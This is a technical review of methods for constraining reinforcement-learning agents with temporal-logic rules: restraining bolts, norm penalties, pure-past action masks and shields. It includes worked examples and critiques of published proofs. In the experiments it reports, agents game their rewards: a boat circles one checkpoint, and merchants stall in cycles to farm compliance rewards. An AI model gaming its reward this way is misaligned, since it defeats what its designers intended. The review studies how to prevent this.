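Few learners train on pure-past reward formulas. Olivieri and colleagues report that most work on logical rewards uses LTLf, which has good tools for turning formulas into automata, and both 2026 systems above use versions of it. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow new specifications, uses future-time logic over infinite runs. Reward machines are also still used, for example in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), "PLTLf" is a future-time logic, and the P appears to stand for "probabilistic" rather than "past".

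Past-time formulas also appear in related work, such as *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, which uses them to specify objectives over infinite runs. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses them in reinforcement learning to rule out actions during training, not to define rewards.

Reward shaping and counterfactual experiences need only the automaton, so future-time formulas have no advantage over past-time ones for these methods. A neural network needs an input of fixed size, and a past-time formula helps here because its number of temporal operators limits how many inputs the tracker adds.

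## How does a restraining bolt work?

In *Star Wars*, a droid's owner can fit it with a restraining bolt to limit what it does. De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed the name for a problem in reinforcement learning where one party builds the learner and another sets rules for it. They describe the world in different terms, and nobody writes down how the two descriptions relate.

The main example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows where it is, where the food and drinks are and where people sit, and it earns a reward for each delivery. With only this reward, it learns to bring one item to anybody by the shortest route. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this requires knowing who each guest is, how old they are and what they have already received, none of which the robot can sense.

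De Giacomo and colleagues give the bolt its own sensors for these facts, and the learner finds out by trial and error how its actions affect the bolt. The host could instead give the robot better sensors and add all the facts to its state, but that would make the robot more expensive and give it many more values to learn. Their method also doesn't require anyone to write down the link between the two descriptions, for example that the guest at the second table is Ben, which would be the traditional approach in knowledge representation.

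### What passes between the bolt and the learner

The learner is an ordinary MDP with states $S$, actions $A$ and its own reward function $R_{ag}$. The bolt consists of a set $L$ of possible truth assignments to its own propositions, and a list of pairs $(\varphi_i, r_i)$, where $\varphi_i$ is an LTLf or LDLf formula about those propositions. Before training, a program turns each formula into its minimal DFA. Each step then goes as follows:

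1. The learner acts, and the world changes.
2. The learner's sensors give its new state $s'$, and the bolt's sensors give $\ell'$, the new truth values of the bolt's propositions.
3. Each DFA reads $\ell'$ and moves from its state $q_i$ to a new state $q_i'$.
4. The bolt adds up the rewards of all the DFAs that are now in accepting states, and sends the learner this sum and the DFAs' states.
5. The learner adds the sum to its own reward and updates its estimates.

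The learner never receives $\ell'$. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short summary of the work, describes passing the DFAs' states to the learner as a single integer. A learner with one spare variable can therefore work with any bolt.

Suppose the guests are Ann, an adult, and Ben, a minor, and the bolt gives a reward of 100 when both have what they should. The DFA needs 17 states, one for each of the 16 possible sets of completed deliveries and one for a broken rule.

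| The robot delivers | The bolt's sensors report | DFA state afterwards | Bolt's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer to Ann | Ann, adult, alcoholic drink | Ann has a drink | 0 |
| a snack to Ben | Ben, minor, snack | Ann has a drink, Ben a snack | 0 |
| juice to Ben | Ben, minor, soft drink | only Ann's snack is missing | 0 |
| a snack to Ann | Ann, adult, snack | everyone served | **100** |

The robot sees the third column only as a series of numbers. If it brings beer to the second table, the number changes to one from which it can no longer earn the 100. After enough episodes it stops bringing beer there, without learning that Ben is a minor. The size of the DFA is a concern for larger parties, since ten guests need $4^{10} + 1$ states, which is over a million.

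### The theorem and a gap in its proof

The DFA's state records whether Ann has already had a snack, information the robot needs when it is standing next to her with one. The coffee robot needed its tracker for the same reason.

The main theorem says that this is all it needs. A learner can find an optimal policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on an MDP whose states are pairs $(q, s)$, where $q$ stands for the states of all the DFAs. The reward is

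$$R(q, s, a, q', s') = R_{ag}(s, a, s') + \sum_{i \,:\, q_i' \text{ accepting}} r_i.$$

According to the theorem, no policy that can use the whole history of such pairs does better than this policy.

The proof starts from the larger process with states $(q, s, \ell)$, which is an MDP by the usual expansion, and then tries to remove $\ell$. The rewards don't stand in the way, because they depend only on $q$, $s$, the action and what follows. For the transitions, De Giacomo and colleagues argue that $q'$ follows from $q$ and $\ell'$, so the old $\ell$ is unnecessary and

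$$P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, \ell, a) = P(q', s', \ell' \mid q, s, a).$$

This doesn't follow. It is true that $q$ and $\ell'$ determine $q'$, but $\ell$ can still affect which $\ell'$ comes next. If the guest in front of the robot is a minor now, that guest will still be a minor when the drink arrives. The proof works with an additional assumption, that for every $\ell$ that can occur together with $q$ and $s$,

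$$P(q', s' \mid q, s, \ell, a) = P(q', s' \mid q, s, a).$$

In words, once the learner knows $q$ and $s$, the bolt's propositions would add no information about what its next action will do. At the party this is true as long as each guest always sits at the same table, because the robot's location then identifies the guest.

A small change to the party example shows what can happen otherwise. Each episode has one guest, who is equally likely to be an adult or a minor. At the door, the robot sees the guest's wristband, which is green for adults and red for minors. It then goes to the bar, where it can no longer see the wristband, and serves beer or juice. Its own reward is 3 for beer and 1 for juice, and the bolt subtracts 10 if a minor gets beer.

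A robot that remembers the wristband serves beer to adults and juice to minors, and earns 2 on average. But the DFA only records whether the robot has just broken the rule, so at the bar the pair $(q, s)$ is the same for adults and minors, and a policy based on this pair has to treat them alike. Always serving beer earns $3 - 5 = -2$ on average and always serving juice earns 1, so the best such policy earns half as much as the robot with memory, and the theorem as stated is false here.

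The host can fix this within the framework by adding the pair (*minor* : 0). This pair never changes the reward, but its DFA records whether the current guest is a minor, and the bolt passes that state to the learner. The robot can then earn 2, but the learner now observes one of the propositions that the bolt was supposed to hide from it.

*Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, acknowledged a related drawback. The restriction rules out policies that can see the bolt's propositions, and those policies might earn more reward.

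### Bolt rules in past-time logic

The bolts use LTLf and LDLf, but De Giacomo and colleagues note that their results also cover past-time formulas. One of their rules concerns the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The player has to finish the columns of bricks from left to right. The paper gives this rule only in words. If $c_i$ means that column $i$ has just lost its last brick, a PLTL formula for three columns is

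$$c_3 \wedge \text{once}\,(c_2 \wedge \text{once } c_1).$$

A column can lose its last brick only once, so the formula is true at one step at most, and its tracker needs two bits.

The paper does print part of a formula for Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot drives around a 5×7 grid and beeps to mark a visit to a cell. There are seven colours with three cells each. One rule requires the robot to visit at least two cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order. Let $v_j$ mean that the robot beeps on cell $j$ of the first colour. The printed part for this colour then has three conditions joined by "and":

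- ¬*beep* until ($v_1 \vee v_2 \vee v_3$)
- for every $j$: always ($v_j$ → next always ¬$v_j$)
- for some $j$: always ($v_j$ → next (¬*beep* until the robot beeps on another cell of this colour))

The first beep must be on the right colour, and no cell may get two beeps. The last condition doesn't force the robot to visit a second cell, as it should, because it only has to hold for one of the three cells and holds vacuously for any cell the robot never visits. A robot that beeps on one cell and then takes one more step satisfies all three conditions. In the experiments the robot visited two cells per colour, so the program probably used a stricter formula than the one printed.

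In PLTL, the designer can reward the second of two visits directly:

$$\bigvee_{j} \Big( \bigvee_{k \neq j} v_k \;\wedge\; \text{previously}\,\big(\neg \textit{beep} \text{ since } (v_j \wedge \neg\,\text{previously once } \textit{beep})\big) \Big)$$

The formula is true when the robot beeps on a cell of the first colour and its only earlier beep was on a different cell of that colour. This can happen only at the second beep, so the robot can earn the reward only once. The tracker needs four variables, which can take five combinations of values: one for no beep yet, one for a single beep on each of the three cells, and one for anything else.

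### What the learners achieved

All the experiments used $n$-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate from the next $n$ rewards the agent receives. De Giacomo and colleagues set $n$ to 100 and the discount factor to 0.999, and had the agent choose a random action 20% of the time. They also used reward shaping based on the DFA. The programs were unoptimised, single-threaded Python.

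| Task | Learner can | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks | move and fire | 5 minutes | columns cleared in order |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks | move only | 1 hour | columns cleared in order |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | move in four directions | 3 minutes | 14 cells |
| Sapientino, all three cells per colour | drive and turn | 1 hour | 21 cells |
| Party with two guests | move, grasp and deliver | 3 minutes | all 4 deliveries |

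The party robot needed about a minute to find a policy that satisfied the host. But the training times are weak evidence of the method's reliability, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose them to be long enough that the learner always found a policy consistent with the rule. They don't claim that these policies were optimal. They also don't compare the results with those of a learner that sees the bolt's propositions, which would show how much the separation hurts performance.

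An episode ended when the formula became true, when it could no longer become true, or after a maximum number of actions. This prevented the learner from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it works only for rules that describe a goal. A pure prohibition such as "never serve alcohol to minors" is already true at the first step, so the episode would end before the robot acted.

Breakout is the most interesting test because it violates the theorem's assumption. The learner observes the paddle and the ball but not the bricks, and the DFA state shows only which columns are finished, yet the ball's next position depends on whether a brick is in its way. This hardly matters for the paddle that can fire, because its best policy is to shoot at the leftmost unfinished column until the DFA changes state, however many bricks are left. The paddle that can only move has a harder problem, but it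 still learned the task within the hour. Using 100-step Sarsa may have helped, because its long stretches of real rewards make the learner less dependent on estimates for states that don't distinguish between brick layouts.

Both paddles used the same bolt. One state representation can also work with different bolts, as De Giacomo and colleagues showed with a game modelled on Minecraft. Learners with the same representation as in Sapientino learned ten tasks that involve collecting resources and using tools. This took 5 minutes if they could move in four directions and 15 minutes if they had to drive and turn.

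### Copying a task from a different agent

In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) inferred the bolt's DFA from demonstrations instead of writing its formulas by hand. An expert performs a task many times and sorts its runs into good and bad. The bolt's sensors record each run, the algorithm L\* infers a DFA from the recordings, and that DFA becomes the bolt of another agent, which may have different sensors and actions.

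L\* needs a teacher to answer its queries. The expert can't do this because it has finished acting and doesn't know the DFA, so the program answers from the recordings. It accepts a DFA that agrees with every recording, and it treats a trace as good unless the expert labelled it bad. The new bolt may therefore reward behaviour that the expert never showed.

WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a web page about the experiments, describes the three tests:

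| Game | Expert | Learner | The only good trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | fires bullets, has no ball | bounces a ball | the three columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | moves in four directions | drives and turns | red, green, blue |
| Minecraft-like | jumps straight to any resource or tool | drives and turns | iron, wood, factory |

In each game, the inferred DFA was consistent with the task, and the learner's policy satisfied the original formula. De Giacomo and colleagues report no learning curves or success rates. They also labeled the runs with a known formula, so the method has not yet been tried on an expert whose rule nobody can write down.

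### How large should the bolt's reward be?

If the bolt's reward is too small, the learner ignores the rule, and if it is too large, the learner may neglect its own task. De Giacomo and colleagues say the bolt's designer only has to know the order of magnitude of the learner's rewards. They leave the choice of the right factor open and don't report the values they used. According to Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), De Giacomo and colleagues found these values by trial and error.

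Neufeld and colleagues give an example in which no value of the bolt's reward, $r$, seems to work. A merchant earns 50 for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The rule is always (*at_tree* → ¬*extract*), which forbids taking wood, and the bolt gives the merchant $r$ at every step where it complies. The merchant can also collect more of these rewards by staying among bandits for 15 steps, with a penalty of 50 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying beats taking the wood only if $r > 103.1$, and going to market beats staying among the bandits only if $r < 60.0$.

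The lower limit assumes that taking the wood costs the merchant $r$ at a single step. But the printed formula remains false after one violation, so the merchant loses $r$ at that step and at the five that follow. The condition is then

$$r > \frac{50 + 100\,\beta^6}{1 + \beta + \ldots + \beta^5} \approx 22.0,$$

and a reward of 40, for example, meets both conditions. The original figures are correct for the PLTL formula ¬(*at_tree* ∧ *extract*), which judges each step separately.

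Stalling is still a real problem. If the merchant could stay among the bandits forever without penalty, $r$ would have to be below 21.6, and no value of $r$ would work for the printed formula either. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents got stuck in cycles to collect more rewards for compliance.

The bolt can avoid the upper limit by giving a reward only when the run ends, which De Giacomo and colleagues allow with a *done* proposition. Suppose the merchant receives $R$ on reaching the market if it has never taken wood, and the same $R$ if it stalls until the bandits kill it. Stalling now only delays the reward, so it is never worthwhile. Obeying is better than taking the wood whenever $R > 100 + 50/\beta^6 \approx 194$. However, if collecting ore took extra time, a very large $R$ would make the merchant skip the ore and hurry to the market.

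Neufeld and colleagues instead used penalties for violations. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) then replaced trial and error with an algorithm that calculates how large the penalties must be for the learner to respect a ranked list of rules. The algorithm works only for fairly small problems. For learners based on neural networks, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) returned to trying out different penalties, but automated the search.

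### What "as much as possible" means

De Giacomo and colleagues say the learner can learn to conform "as much as possible" to the bolt's rules. Formally, this means an optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the learner's own rewards and the bolt's. Suppose one policy follows the rule half the time and earns 10 of the learner's own reward, while another follows it 90% of the time and earns none. If the bolt gives a reward of 20 for following the rule, the expected totals are 20 for the first policy and 18 for the second, so the learner should choose the first, which breaks the rule more often. The second is better only if the bolt's reward is above 25.

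The phrase's meaning also depends on how the designer divides up the rules. If one formula covers all ten guests at a party and there is no juice left for the only minor, the robot can't earn the bolt's reward however well it treats the other nine, so it has no incentive to follow the rule. With a separate formula for each guest, it can still earn nine of the ten rewards.

The 2018 version stated that an optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the formulas. The later paper withdraws this claim and does not guarantee strict compliance, either during or after training. A bolt can require things that the learner is unable to do. Proving that a trained policy obeys the rules requires a model of how the learner's actions affect the bolt's propositions, which is not needed just to use a bolt.

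## Is a reward enough to enforce a constraint?

A restraining bolt only adds numbers to a learner's reward, so a learner that maximises its total will break a rule whenever the task pays more than the breach costs. Take the robot that needs permission for each step in a restricted area. The designer can penalise unauthorised entry with the past-time pair

$$\big(\textit{restr} \wedge \neg\,\text{previously}\,(\neg\textit{restr} \text{ since } \textit{perm}) : -x\big).$$

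Suppose a coffee delivery earns $r = 10$ and nobody has given permission. A shortcut puts the robot in the restricted area at step 1 and at the visitor's desk at step 2, while the corridor takes six steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth $8.1 - 0.9x$ and the corridor 5.3. The robot therefore obeys only if

$$x > \frac{r(\beta^2 - \beta^6)}{\beta} \approx 0.31\,r = 3.1.$$

With a penalty of 2, the shortcut is still worth 6.3, so the robot should take it.

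A penalty of 4 works only while the task stays the same. If the robot's owner raises the reward for a delivery to 20, the penalty has to exceed 6.2. If somebody blocks the corridor, the robot can deliver only by taking the shortcut, and the penalty has to exceed 9 even with the original reward. The bolt's designer may not know about either change.

### A penalty for any task

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that is large enough whatever the task rewards. They consider undiscounted episodes that end in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. In an expanded process, an unsafe state can be one in which the tracker has just recorded a breach, so the idea also covers rules about history. If the task's rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for ending in an unsafe state should be below

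$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected length of an episode, and $C$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. A risky policy can add at most $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$ to the task reward at each step, for about $D$ steps. It may raise the chance of a breach by only $C$, so the penalty must be $1/C$ times the total gain to cancel it. For rewards between −1 and 10, episodes of 20 steps and $C = 0.05$, the penalty is 4,400. As printed, the definition makes $C$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe everywhere, so it should compare only policies whose risks differ.

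In a grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning. Their practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the learner's value function during training, so the learner enters unsafe states while the estimate is still too small. For limits on accumulated cost, such as a fuel budget, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state. It then derives a penalty above which every optimal policy keeps the expected cost within its limits.

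For some requirements, no fixed set of rewards is enough. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region but not at the base. The right policy divides its time equally among the three places. If each place gives the same reward per step, every policy earns the same, including one that never leaves the first region. If the rewards differ, the agent earns more by staying in one region, or by moving between one region and the base, than by dividing its time equally.

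Their solution raises a region's reward when the agent has spent too little time there, and includes the current rewards in the state. The rewards then record how far the agent has fallen short in each region, and in the long run the agent meets both requirements with probability 1.

Whether a trade-off is a fault depends on how strict the rule is. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts penalties for things a designer merely wants to discourage, but not as a substitute for non-negotiable requirements.

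### Penalties for breaking norms

The original bolt rewards the agent for obeying a rule, so it also rewards the agent when a conditional rule doesn't apply. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the normative restraining bolt, which gives no reward for compliance and penalises each violation. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something that brings a sanction when breached. With this bolt, waiting among the bandits in the earlier merchant example brings no reward, so there is no upper limit and any penalty above 103.1 is enough.

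Neufeld and colleagues use three kinds of obligation. In the table, $b$ is the event that triggers the obligation, $a$ is what the agent must do and $d$ is the deadline. Neufeld and colleagues write the violations in LTLf, and the last column gives past-time formulas for the same violations.

| Obligation | Violation in LTLf | Penalty formula in PLTL |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ whenever $b$ | eventually ($b$ ∧ ¬$a$) | $b$ ∧ ¬$a$ |
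| $a$ at every step from $b$ until $d$ | eventually ($b$ ∧ (¬$d$ until ¬$a$)) | ¬$a$ ∧ ($b$ ∨ previously (¬$d$ since ($b$ ∧ ¬$d$))) |
| $a$ at least once after $b$ and before $d$ | eventually ($b$ ∧ (¬$a$ until $d$)) | $d$ ∧ ($b$ ∨ previously ((¬$a$ ∧ ¬$d$) since ($b$ ∧ ¬$a$ ∧ ¬$d$))) |

The LTLf formulas are persistent, so they would penalise the agent forever after one violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. It returns to its initial state for the first and third kinds of obligation, and to its state just before the violation for the second kind.

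The second reset can cancel an obligation that should still apply. Suppose a robot must keep a door shut from a fire alarm until the all-clear, and the door is open when the alarm sounds. The automaton registers a violation and returns to its state before the alarm, in which no obligation applies. The robot receives one penalty and can then leave the door open without another. The past-time formula penalises every step at which the door is open until the all-clear, and needs no reset. Neufeld and colleagues' case studies don't include an obligation of this kind.

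Norms often also cover what to do after a breach, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must give up its goods instead of fighting. If one formula required both, entering the area would already violate it, and fighting would add no further penalty. Neufeld and colleagues instead use separate penalties, 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for refusing to unload during an attack.

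In the experiment, the merchant had to keep moving toward the market, which took it through one dangerous area. It unloaded there and then avoided a second dangerous area. The reset matters here too, because without it the merchant would have received the same penalties whether or not it entered the second area.

The paper encodes an exception as a reward that cancels a penalty. Taking wood carries a penalty of 100, but taking it with no wood in the inventory also earns a reward of 100, so the first piece has no net penalty. The merchant took wood exactly once. In a third test, the merchant received a penalty of 50 if it didn't reach the market before sunset, and it chose a shorter, less profitable route. For each test, the paper shows one path after 5,000 training episodes, but it doesn't report how many violations the merchant committed while learning.

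### From a ranking of norms to penalties

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues let the designer rank the norms instead of choosing numerical penalties. Their method treats the violations of each norm as a separate objective, alongside the agent's own task. Convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of penalties. A linear program then computes the smallest penalties that make the agent follow the ranking.

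They prove that a policy that is optimal under these penalties minimises violations of the highest-ranked norm. Among the policies that do this, it minimises violations of the second norm, and so on down the list. However, the theorem applies to discounted violations. At a discount factor of 0.9, one violation at step 1 counts as 0.9, while two violations at step 10 count as about 0.7 together. An optimal policy can therefore break a rule twice later on instead of once early.

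In the main test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding danger, and every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. With only the rule against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both rules, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for danger, so the more important rule got the smaller penalty. This can work only because the merchant also earns income at the market, which gives it another incentive to make the trip. The penalties depend on the task as well as the ranking, so the designer would have to recompute them if market prices changed.

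For the two rules about bandits, the algorithm found minimum penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, so the hand-picked values of 5 and 120 were both about 1.75 times as large as necessary. Because the objectives are separate, a designer can also switch a norm on or off without retraining. In one test, permission to take a first piece of wood took effect after 15 steps, and the merchant passed the first tree and used the second. But the value estimates describe the future under the old norms, so the agent's behaviour after a switch may not be optimal.

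The calculation took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory for two norms on a small map. A strict ranking can also stop an agent from acting. If avoiding collisions always comes first, the best policy for a self-driving car is to stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk.

Neufeld and colleagues addressed both problems in 2026, using neural networks and the game Pac-Man. They tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and scored the resulting policies. Higher-ranked norms had more weight in the score, but a large improvement in a lower norm could still outweigh a small loss in a higher one. Each combination required training five policies, and the longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so the search took about 2,500 core-hours for the hardest sets of norms.

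The table shows results for PPO agents, averaged over 20 policies with 10,000 games each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and the "hungry" norm requires eating one before the score reaches 100.

| Norms | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that break "hungry" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.64 | 73% | 1,498 |
| vegan | 0.005 | – | 839 |
| hungry | – | 6% | 1,441 |
| hungry, then vegan | 1.03 | 4% | 909 |

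With both norms, the agent usually ate exactly one ghost, as the ranking requires. A deep Q-network failed on this combination and won only 18% of its games. For the vegan norm alone, the search produced a penalty of 1,637, although a ghost is worth only 200 points. Even with that penalty, the trained PPO agents ate a ghost about once in 200 games.

### Removing the forbidden actions

Varricchione and colleagues take the choice away from the learner. In pure-past action masking, the designer gives each action a past-time formula that says when the agent may take it. For the restricted area, the formula for the action *enter* is

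$$\neg\textit{restr} \text{ since } \textit{perm}.$$

Before each step, the mask evaluates the formulas on the history so far and allows only the actions whose formulas are true. A robot without permission therefore can't take the shortcut, however large the reward for coffee. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but must know which action leads into the restricted area, whereas a restraining bolt only has to detect that the robot is there.

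The mask is a past-time tracker that stores the truth value of every subformula and adds these values to the learner's state. As with other trackers, the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning on the expanded process can find the best policy that the mask permits. The agent also never takes a forbidden action during training, regardless of what the learner observes, but the optimality result depends on those observations. The learner receives all the truth values, including those of the mask's basic propositions, such as whether a guest is a minor. This avoids the gap in the restraining bolt's theorem, where the learner observes only the automata's states, but it gives up some of the separation between the two descriptions of the world.

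One experiment repeated the drinks party with four guests. The mask permitted *serve* only if the guest hadn't yet had an item of that kind, and never permitted alcohol for a minor. Over ten runs of 4,000 episodes, the agent with the mask learned to complete all four deliveries sooner than the agent with a restraining bolt. Varricchione and colleagues say this is because it had fewer actions to try. The agent with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, because it had to learn from its violations.

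The other experiment used a boat race in which the agent can earn reward without completing a lap. The boat loses 1 for every move and gains 3 for each checkpoint it enters clockwise, so moving back and forth over one checkpoint earns 1 every two moves. An ordinary Q-learning agent did this and made no net progress. The mask permitted each direction only after certain checkpoints. For example, the boat could move west only if the last checkpoint it entered was in the south or east. With the mask, the agent reached the maximum performance of 100.

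A mask can forbid actions, but it can't make the agent do anything useful. At the party, the mask only stops the robot from giving a guest more than one drink or more than one snack, so the robot still needs a reward for making the deliveries.

### Shields

A shield also restricts the learner's actions, but a program computes the restrictions. The designer supplies a simplified model of how the world can change and a future-time formula for what must always be true. The program combines them into a game between the agent and its environment, and finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent in these states. For a car heading toward a cliff, the shield blocks "continue" while there is still time to brake.

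The standard example is a water tank that must hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. A shield's designer writes down these facts and the program finds the level at which opening the valve becomes unsafe, whereas a mask's designer has to calculate it by hand. An open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, so the agent may open it only at 93 litres or below. With the valve closed, the tank can lose 3 litres in that time, so the agent may close it only at 4 litres or above.

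Building a shield can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, plus the work of modelling the world. Masks avoid both, but this comparison doesn't count the designer's own reasoning. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask can reproduce any shield if its formulas can refer to everything the shield observes, including the state of the shield's model. In a 2023 talk on the method, Natasha Alechina, one of its inventors, noted that the translated formulas can be very large.

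### When no action is left

The theorem about masks assumes that at least one action is always available. The published formulas for the water tank violate this assumption. They permit *open* only at 93 litres or below, and *close* only if the valve hasn't been open or has been open for three seconds. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 one second later. The level is now too high for *open*, and the valve hasn't been open long enough for *close*, so no action is available. The 93-litre limit should apply only when the agent opens a closed valve. While the valve is open, the mask should permit *open* for the rest of the three seconds, and after that only up to 97 litres.

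The boat race has a similar problem. If the boat starts between checkpoints, the printed formulas for all four directions are false, because it hasn't visited any checkpoint yet. Adding "or no checkpoint so far" to each formula lets it leave its starting position.

A shield built from an accurate model avoids such dead ends if the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks in advance that a safe action exists in every state, including for rules about history such as "don't go round in circles". A mask's designer could use a similar check, but it would require a model of the world, which masks were supposed to avoid.

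If every action carries some risk, a shield that enforces a strict rule may have to block them all. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) instead defines safety in terms of probability. Its shield gives a formal guarantee during training and testing, but the designer must know the part of the world's dynamics that affects safety.

A mask can enforce the merchant's duty after a breach by permitting only *unload* during an attack, but it can't enforce "avoid dangerous areas if possible" unless the designer already knows when another route exists. Penalties work without that knowledge, and they still give the agent a reason to limit the damage when it can't avoid a breach.
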